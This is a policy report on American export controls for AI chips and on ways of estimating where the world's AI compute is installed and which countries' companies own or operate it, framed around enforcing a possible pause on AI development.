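Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two classes of approved company. A "universal" validated end user had to come from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, and a single authorisation let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. A "national" validated end user could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its authorisation covered only specified locations. Two companies building identical data centres in Malaysia could therefore need different permissions because their parent companies were in different countries.

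A universal company also had to keep at least 75 percent of its total compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. If it was American, it had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

For example, an American company with 1,000,000 H100e had to keep at least 500,000 at home and at least 750,000 in the first tier, including those at home. (BIS counted in its own unit, but the percentages work the same way.) The company could put up to 250,000 H100e in the middle tier, but only 70,000 in any one country, so using the full allowance meant building in at least four countries.

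Now suppose the company had wanted 100,000 H100e in Malaysia, 30,000 over the limit. For 100,000 to equal 7 percent of its worldwide total, it would have had to expand that total to about 1,430,000, adding roughly 400,000 H100e elsewhere to gain 30,000 in Malaysia.

These limits would have made a pause easier to organise, although that was not their purpose. The American government would have had territorial jurisdiction over at least half of each approved American company's compute, and it and its 18 partners would together have had jurisdiction over at least three quarters. At most a quarter could have been in other countries, where Washington would have had to rely on the company's nationality alone. The rules in force today set no such minimums.

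BIS never enforced the Diffusion rule. Most of its requirements for exporters were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, after a 120-day delay. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule, told enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

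The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, warning that it would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. The Biden administration had argued that the most important AI training should stay in the United States and allied countries, and that fixed limits would make it harder to smuggle chips or rent them to Chinese companies. The AI company Anthropic supported the rule but wanted a smaller allowance for licence-free orders.

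The diplomatic objection matters most for a pause, because a pause would need the cooperation of many middle-tier governments. But the concern about diversion outlasted the rule, and eighteen months later the Trump administration imposed licence requirements on five of the same countries.

The withdrawal also left some exporters unsure whether BIS was still enforcing the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips going to Chinese subsidiaries. The Diffusion rule had moved that requirement into its own worldwide requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the headquarters requirement.

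American regulations forbid anyone to use or service a controlled item that they know was exported unlawfully, so in that case BIS can restrict the use of chips that are already installed. But BIS preferred to control new deliveries, and the same guidance told bona fide data-centre operators that, "until further notice", it did not require them to stop using their chips.

### What is in force in December 2026

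| Measure | What it tests | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters requirement of 2023 | Headquarters of the recipient or its ultimate parent | In force since 17 November 2023 |
| Destination list of 2023 | Country receiving the chips | In force, with later additions |
| AI Diffusion rule | Country and headquarters | Never enforced; formally repealed on 19 November 2026 |
| Review policy of January 2026 | Type of chip going to China or Macau | In force; case-by-case review for certain chips |
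| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Country, recipient's headquarters and user's headquarters | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 18 January 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | Ownership of 50 percent or more by listed parties | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled chips | A bill; the House has passed it and the Senate has not |

The remote-access rule is the largest change since 2023. It combines a control on countries with a control on customers. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into effect first and will consider public comments later.

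The country control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). So for chips going to a site in Kuala Lumpur, a Malaysian company needs a licence, an American company's subsidiary doesn't, and a Chinese company's subsidiary needs one that BIS will usually refuse. Special terms apply to the United Arab Emirates.

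The customer control applies in every foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of 25,000 H100e would reach the threshold by renting about 3 percent of its capacity to such companies. Sites that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several buildings.

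American operators are not exempt from this second control, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS waives the licence for Malaysia if a company has its headquarters in the United States, but the company still needs permission to rent large amounts of compute to a Chinese customer.

An exception covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. To apply the exception, somebody must know what the chips are doing as well as who is renting them. Enforcing a pause that spared some kinds of computing would require the same information.

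BIS has also reinterpreted the 2023 headquarters test, which covers chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now maintains that these words have always included chips that a Chinese company uses remotely, if the company takes more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS advises companies that read the words more narrowly to report themselves. Nvidia has adopted the same threshold and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

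### Authority over chips that are already installed

The November rule closes part of the gap after delivery. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the chips. A data centre that starts renting compute above the threshold to a Chinese company must therefore obtain a licence for machines it already has, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must warn customers of this when shipping, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

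Suppose that the Chinese company's rental of the hypothetical Malaysian cluster predates the rule. For the rental to continue, the data centre must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or face restrictions on future exports. WilmerHale adds that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition the continued rental would break. The threat of export restrictions is stronger against a company that needs new chips every year than against one that is content with the chips it has.

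Compliance also wouldn't make the cluster idle, since the operator could find another customer. To use this legal technique for a pause, BIS would have to prohibit a kind of use, such as training above a certain scale, for every customer. It would then claim that any operator that kept training was making an unauthorised transfer.

BIS can also put pressure on host governments. It has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. These measures would give Malaysia a reason to cooperate.

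BIS can also control chips earlier, when they are manufactured. Foundries and packaging companies anywhere in the world need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS recognises the designer as approved or authorised. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and need individual approval. The headquarters test therefore applies before the chip is installed in any country. To enforce a pause, BIS could use the licence requirement to stop new supply at a few factories, but this would not affect accelerators already in service.

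### The Remote Access Security Act

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to make the November rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was none of these. WilmerHale also points out that BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

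BIS's argument is strongest for chips that shipped after 19 November, because the supplier could attach the condition when the old law plainly applied. It is weaker for chips that arrived earlier, without any warning about future use. If a court ruled that serving a new customer is not a transfer, BIS would lose much of its claim over installed machines but keep its control over shipments.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of that doubt. It would add remote access to the activities BIS may regulate, and let BIS issue licences and impose penalties for it. The House of Representatives passed the bill, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators from both parties sponsor a companion bill, S. 3519, but the Senate had not passed either version by early December. The Standard, citing Reuters, reported that several lawmakers hoped to attach this and other chip bills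 to the annual defence bill. If that fails, the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

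## Count compute by where it is installed

The host country can stop a running cluster most directly, even without a new law from Congress, because only its officials may enter the building. How much compute each government could stop this way depends on where the world's accelerators are. No public register lists them, so researchers estimate their locations from trade records, satellite images, company announcements and cloud providers' catalogues. The main estimates put roughly three quarters of AI compute in the United States, with China a distant second, but they are much less reliable for every other country.

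### Epoch AI's count from customs records

The broadest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It released its AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database, on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

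That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Japan, Britain, Norway, Sweden, Finland and the rest of Europe. If location alone decides jurisdiction, the United States and China could together stop about 82 percent of this compute, and the rest would depend on dozens of other governments. Figures for individual countries in this group are scarce and unreliable. An explainer from the Hindi news outlet ABP Live puts India's share of the world's compute at 1.6 percent but names no source.

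Epoch can attempt such a count because the supply chain has a bottleneck. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory and seals them into a usable part, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. An analyst can start with what leaves Taiwan and follow it through other countries' customs records. Chips that a country makes for its own use may never cross a border, so the explorer also draws on domestic production data, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so a mistake in the Chinese production figures would barely change the world total, though it could noticeably change China's own share.

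The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 percent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. The newsletter is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with Epoch's total. Epoch's Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly 37 percent of all compute delivered by mid-2026 arrived in the first half of that year, 38 percent in 2025 and 25 percent earlier. Weighting the yearly American shares by these percentages gives 72 percent, the same as Epoch's figure for the overall American share.

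Recent deliveries make up so much of the total that any count by location is soon out of date. If the growth rate and the 78 percent share both held until the end of 2026, the American share of all compute since 2022 would reach about 74 percent.

### What trade records miss

Customs officers record goods when they cross a border, and a chip may cross several borders before anyone switches it on. The resulting trade figures can look odd. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers, buys more semiconductors from the United States than it sells there.

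Raw import totals would badly misstate where AI compute is installed. Hong Kong led the world in chip imports in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, and together with China, Singapore and South Korea it took more than half of all imported processors. The United States imported a proportionally smaller share. Hong Kong's total is high because traders there re-export much of what they buy. The customs category also mixes accelerators with the processors in ordinary electronics. World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site, warns that even a wider set of product codes can't separate AI hardware from everyday chips and computers.

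A hypothetical shipment shows how the methods can give different results. A Taiwanese factory sends servers containing 10,000 H100e to a dealer in Singapore, who declares them to customs again and ships them all to Malaysia. A Malaysian data centre with room and power for 8,000 H100e installs 5,000 of them and keeps 1,000 in a warehouse. Smugglers take the other 4,000 to China without declaring them.

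| Method | Singapore | Malaysia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up each country's imports | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Subtract declared re-exports | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Estimate from satellite images and permits | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| List known clusters | 0 | 5,000, if the owner announces the cluster | 0 |
| Survey cloud regions | Nothing found | Accelerators for rent, quantity unknown | Nothing found |
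| What is really there | 0 | 6,000, of which 5,000 are running | 4,000 |

Subtracting re-exports removes the double count in Singapore, but it doesn't account for chips that left Malaysia undeclared or distinguish chips in use from chips in a warehouse. The explorer measures the flow of compute into each country since 2022, whereas a pause acts on the stock, the machines installed and working at the time. The flow overstates the stock when chips break, wait for electricity or are resold abroad. It also omits chips from before 2022, but these matter little now because so much capacity has arrived since.

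Customs forms also usually list a shipment's value or weight, so analysts have to convert dollars into H100e. If buyers in one country pay more per chip than buyers in another, an analyst who assumes a single price will overestimate the first country's compute.

### Satellite images and building permits

Customs data can suggest how much compute entered Malaysia but not which building it went to. Analysts can estimate the compute in a particular building from satellite images and permits. Images show when construction finishes and how much cooling equipment stands outside, and permits may state how much electricity or backup generation the site can use. An analyst uses this information to estimate the power available for computing, then divides by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. The result is wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong chip or if some of the halls are still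 empty.

Epoch runs a separate explorer that counts compute by where it is installed. By 16 September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The average site therefore holds about half a percent of the total, more than many countries are likely to have. An official planning a pause would find this list more useful than a trade table, because it identifies sites that inspectors can visit.

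The list is still far from complete, even for the United States. If all 86 sites were American, they would account for only 44 of the 72 percentage points that the customs count assigns to the country. At least 28 points, more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, would be in American buildings that are not on the list, though this figure is approximate because the two estimates have different dates and methods. Large new buildings in open country are easy to photograph, but a few thousand accelerators in an older data centre in London or Tokyo can't be identified from above, and not every country publishes its permits.

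Researchers can study a Chinese site from outside, too. Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outside estimates like this would matter if China joined a pause but refused inspections.

Including planned sites can badly distort a count, because a country can announce a very large cluster years before it has any chips to switch off. A graphic on the data site Voronoi ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100e on around 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to equal about 122 H100s, whereas the Google TPUs that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5. Most likely, the compute figure includes data centres that haven't been built yet and the chip figure doesn't.

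### Lists of clusters and surveys of cloud regions

Before the customs count, the usual figures for each country's share of compute came from a list of known clusters. In the list compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance, China had 15 percent, and everyone else had 10 percent. Epoch AI called the roles of Germany, Japan and France marginal as of May 2025, although all three had long been leaders in traditional high-performance computing.

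The list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute, so its shares were reliable only if the missing 80 to 90 percent had a similar distribution, which it probably didn't. Applying the newsletter's yearly shares and the same growth rate to May 2025 gives the United States about 65 percent of the compute delivered by then, which would mean the list overstated the American share by around ten points. American companies like to announce their largest clusters, and a list built from public information will pick those up first.

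Secrecy causes the opposite error for China, an undercount. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch's cluster data and described the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data included only verified systems and information about China's infrastructure is limited. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Yet the list gave China 15 percent, and the newer customs count gives it about 10, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. Part of the difference may be real, because American deliveries have grown so fast since 2025, and part probably comes from the many smaller installations in other countries that the list missed.

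Cluster lists offer detail that customs records lack. Epoch's list had more than 500 entries as of its March 2026 update. It has fields for a cluster's location, owner and users, and for how certain the researchers are that it exists. It also marks possible duplicates and clusters that a later one has replaced. Without those marks, someone adding up the entries could count an expanded cluster twice, under its old and new names.

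Cloud surveys are narrower, recording which countries have accelerators for rent from cloud companies. A cloud company divides its service into regions, each a group of data centres in a named place, and lists the kinds of machine customers can rent in each region. Researchers can use these lists to identify the countries that offer accelerators. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, an article in the Croatian computing magazine Mreža, reports from a University of Oxford analysis that 33 countries have data centres able to train or run AI models, and 24 have the kind of compute relevant to training advanced ones.

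A survey of this kind can't measure coverage, because it counts a region with a hundred accelerators the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also misses clusters that companies build only for themselves. But it gives a rough idea of how many governments a pause might have to include. If about thirty countries share the 18 percent of compute outside the United States and China, they average around 0.6 percent each, though the real distribution is surely much less even.

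### H100-equivalents, megawatts and numbers of chips

Two researchers who agreed on the location of every chip could still give a country different shares, depending on whether they counted chips or computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, partly because it relies more on weaker chips. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the capacity of the average one elsewhere. A pause that limited the number of chips would give China's hardware much more weight than a pause that limited compute would.

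The H100-equivalent partly corrects for this difference. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that the calculation, which Epoch also uses, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The unit doesn't account for memory size, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, or software quality, so two chips with the same H100e rating can perform very differently.

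Inference, the work of running a finished model, depends heavily on memory. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared it with the older measure, 8-bit compute. Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The newest chips evidently gain most from the switch to the new index, so countries that can buy them freely would probably have a larger share under it, and China a smaller one.

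Megawatts are an attractive measure because outsiders can estimate a site's electricity supply without knowing what is inside, but they don't reflect that new chips do more work per watt. Epoch finds that the record for power in a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). If two countries each run 100 megawatts of accelerators, but one country's chips are twice as efficient, that country has two thirds of their combined compute.

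Using the wrong power figure causes much larger errors. ABP Live puts India's data-centre capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026, puts the power needs of AI chips worldwide at over 10 gigawatts. Dividing the first figure by the second would give India up to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, about nine times the share that ABP Live reports. This result is too high because it compares all of India's data centres, most of which presumably hold ordinary servers, with the world's AI chips alone.

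The Decoder's world total comes from yet another method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of accelerators at more than 15 million H100e, based on financial reports, company disclosures and similar evidence. Sales data are good for estimating how much compute exists, but they show who bought the chips better than where they are installed. Epoch AI points out that a company headquartered in one country may build its data centres in another.

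### Smuggled chips

Smuggling moves compute from one government's territory to another's without changing the official count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China in violation of American export controls through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000, and the true number is likely higher because much smuggling goes undetected.

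China's own total is very uncertain. Epoch's low estimate of smuggled compute, nearly 300,000 H100e, equals about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that those sources supplied about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of the compute inside China at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

ChinaTalk reached a total of about 2.8 million H100e by two separate methods, one counting supply and the other estimating demand, but claimed confidence only to within an order of magnitude. The total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, so it is not a count by location. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* recalls that the newsletter's April estimate put this remote use at more than a third of China's compute. Subtracting a third leaves just under 1.9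 million H100e inside China, close to the roughly 2 million that Epoch's median implies.

The effect on the world map is smaller. Epoch's median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the total then grew 2.5-fold a year, the same chips were about 2 percent of it by mid-2026, and the 1.6 million at the top of the range were a little under 5 percent. If the customs count wrongly places all the smuggled chips in third countries, correcting it would raise China's share from about 10 to about 12 percent at the median and lower everyone else's from 18 to 16. At the top of the range, China would have nearly 15 percent and everyone else a little over 13. Chips smuggled during 2026 would add to the shift.

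Chinese and Malaysian trade records, for example, disagree about server shipments from Malaysia to China. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of these imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A count based on the Malaysian figures would place $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia that Chinese customs recorded as arriving in China.

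Juniewicz describes the gap as consistent with smuggling. That caution is appropriate because trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. If a server travels from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, China may record its origin, Malaysia, while Malaysia records its next stop, Hong Kong. The $3.2 billion gap would also account for only a sixth of Epoch's median smuggling estimate, since it would buy about 107,000 H100e at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

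### What registration and location checks would add

All these methods infer a chip's location from indirect evidence, such as a customs form or a cooling tower. With a register, governments could ask the owner directly. Each entry would give the chip's serial number, site, owner and operator, and the owner would have to report a move or a sale. Governments could then add up the entries to get country totals. A register would also show which chips are in use and which are in storage.

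Under the November export rule, suppliers must send BIS monthly reports when they ship to American-headquartered buyers in Malaysia and the four other countries the rule singles out. These reports are the closest thing to a register so far, but they don't track chips after delivery and they omit everything that arrived before the rule. Licence applications from other buyers in the five countries will give BIS similar information. Neither source would help other governments much unless Washington shared it.

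Owners can enter false locations in a register, and smugglers won't register their chips at all. A location check tests a registered location by timing the chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, because the answer requires a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds has made a round trip of at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China.

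The check works well for confirming that a chip is nearby but poorly for locating a missing one. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, and a smuggled chip never replies if its new owner disconnects it from the internet. The authorities would know that 4,000 H100e had disappeared from Malaysia, which customs records would not show, but they would have to find the chips by other means.

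Counting compute by territory is also difficult when data centres are close to borders. Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, lies across a narrow strait from Singapore. A timing check accurate to 100 kilometres can keep chips out of China, which is what export officials want, but it can't show whether they are in Malaysia or Singapore. Only a register backed by inspections could establish which country they are in.

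The main American proposal for such checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on controlled chips before export, and licence holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The requirement would apply only to exports, so it would not count the chips that stay in the United States or those China makes for itself. It would mainly improve the figures for the 18 percent in other countries, where present estimates are weakest.

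## Count compute by the nationality of owner and operator

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not which foreign governments can give orders to the companies that own or operate it. That requires a second count, by the companies' nationality. By the best public estimates, American companies owned at least 79 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than was installed in the United States. Counting by nationality is harder than counting by location because the same chip can count for several countries.

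### Assigning a cluster to a country

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the owner, the operator and the user. The purchase contract identifies the owner, whoever holds the administrative passwords is usually the operator, and the rental agreement identifies the user.
2. Note where each company is incorporated, then follow its shareholders upwards to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain that no other company controls.
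3. If several groups own a company together, as in a joint venture, either assign all its chips to the partner in control or divide them by shareholding.
4. If the owner leases the chips out, decide whether to count them for the owner, which has title, or for the company that leases them and has them at its disposal.
5. Look behind any special-purpose company, which investors create to hold one asset and borrow against it. Such a company may have a registered office and no staff.

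The hypothetical Malaysian cluster shows how much the count depends on these choices. Suppose it has 10,000 H100e and its Singaporean owner is a special-purpose company, owned 60 percent by a Japanese investment fund and 40 percent by an American cloud company. The special-purpose company leases the chips to the cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary, which operates them. The user is the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company.

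| Test | Country that gets the 10,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| Owner, by incorporation | Singapore |
| Owner, by majority shareholder | Japan |
| Owner, divided by shareholding | Japan 6,000, United States 4,000 |
| Company that leases the chips, by ultimate parent | United States |
| Operator, by incorporation | Malaysia |
| Operator, by ultimate parent | United States |
| User, by incorporation | Singapore |
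| User, by ultimate parent | China |

The table lists five countries, and a lender could add a sixth. For example, if a British bank financed the chips and the owner stopped paying, the bank might take them.

Dividing the chips by shareholding is a poor guide to who could carry out a pause, because a 40 percent shareholder can't normally shut down 40 percent of the machines. The nationality of the operator's ultimate parent is the most useful, followed by that of the owner's ultimate parent, but the best worldwide data are about owners.

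In many cases, counting by owner or by operator assigns the compute to the same country. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026. According to Epoch AI, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. All four companies are American.

### Who owns the world's accelerators

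Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) gives the most complete public estimate of who owns AI compute. It estimates that five American hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies, held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or roughly 5 million H100e, most of it in its own TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent.

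Epoch AI's data run through the end of 2025. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and by 30 November 2026 it had not added a newer quarter.

The researchers began with the number of chips sold and divided them among the buyers. They gave Google all the TPUs and Amazon all its own Trainium chips, because neither company was known to have delivered any to outside buyers by the end of 2025. They assigned Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and go to many more buyers, so dividing them took several steps:

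1. Nvidia's own statements put the largest cloud companies' share of its data-centre revenue at around half.
2. Financial analysts estimate how much each company buys. Their figures give Microsoft about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.
3. The researchers convert shares of revenue into shares of chips, adding 3 to 6 percent because the largest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips and pay $90 for what costs everyone else $100, the average price is $95. A hyperscaler's dollar then buys 95/90, or about 1.06, times as many chips as the average dollar.
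4. They compare the result with what each company says it spends on equipment and buildings. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's part of Meta's spending would have fallen in the middle of an AI building boom. The researchers therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

They used data-centre capacity to estimate the compute of two other American companies. They put xAI, now part of SpaceX, at about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the cloud company CoreWeave at about 852,000, including chips it had bought but not yet installed.

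Epoch AI defines ownership informally, because it wants to know which companies control compute rather than what appears on their balance sheets. It attributes rented compute to the cloud company, even if an AI developer uses all of it. If a technology company shares ownership with investors, Epoch AI may attribute all the chips to the technology company. For example, it attributes all of SpaceX's Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. It would probably also attribute all 10,000 H100e of the Malaysian cluster to the American cloud company, which holds only 40 percent of the cluster's owner. This approach suits a pause better than strict legal title would, but it leaves out investors whose governments might also claim a say.

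### What "China" and "Other" contain

The "China" category covers companies based in mainland China and does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. It consists of Huawei's chips, the weaker models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export rules, and Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought before the first controls in 2022. The researchers therefore infer the buyer's nationality mostly from the type of chip. If a Chinese group's Singaporean subsidiary bought standard Nvidia chips for a site in Malaysia, those chips would probably be counted under "Other".

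Epoch AI counts smuggled chips in a separate category, which its main chart leaves out by default. Adding the median estimate, about 3 percent of the world's stock, raises the Chinese share from just over 5 percent to nearly 9 percent. That is close to the 10 percent of compute located in China according to customs and production data. The ownership data cover only five chip designers and so miss accelerators from Huawei's Chinese competitors, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

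"Other" covers chips that the researchers have not assigned to a named company. It includes many American owners, such as Tesla and national laboratories, as well as many smaller cloud companies. It also includes much of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote but that companies mostly own. These projects supplied 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. According to Nvidia, as cited by Epoch AI, the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

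By these figures, American companies owned at least 79 percent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent. xAI, CoreWeave and Tesla owned another 1.5 million H100e, or nearly 8 percent, including the 120,000 that Tesla reported in September 2025. Chinese companies owned almost 9 percent, counting smuggled chips. Nobody has published the nationality of the owners of the remaining 12 or 13 percent.

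### Owners and users

Many of the companies that train the best-known models own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from September, estimates how much compute five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, whoever owned it:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90 percent interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
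| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is less than a third of the chips sold by then, but many of those had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that between 12 and 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. The five developers would then have used between 38 and 51 percent of the compute that a pause could have stopped. The nationality of the remaining users is mostly unknown.

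OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones. The company disclosed using 1.9 gigawatts of computing power, which the researchers converted into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

Anthropic's figure relies heavily on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's. If the two companies had paid the same price per H100e over the year, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added much of its compute late in the year.

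It isn't always clear who the user is, either. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models on its cloud, so a customer's request may run on Amazon's machines, with Amazon and Anthropic sharing the revenue. Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves the compute that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it. Counting these cases differently could change the two developers' totals by 10 to 25 percent. A developer may also be unable to redirect or stop machines that its cloud partner runs.

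Counting the largest developers' compute by user instead of owner changes which company it is assigned to but usually not which country, because American developers rent mostly from American clouds. The choice of nationality test matters more. DeepMind, one of the world's two largest users of AI compute, is British if nationality depends on the location of the head office, which is in London, but American if it depends on the ultimate parent company.

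When Oracle rents chips outside China to ByteDance, the cluster is American by owner and Chinese by user. A count by user also goes out of date faster than a count by owner, because a single rental contract can change who uses the chips without changing who owns them. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

### American operators outside the United States

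No comparable worldwide estimate exists for operators. The nearest substitute is the operator study by Richardson and colleagues, who found 775 projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, representing $360 billion in investment. They asked the search tool Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it gave no clear result, and reviewed every entry themselves. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for compute.

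| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
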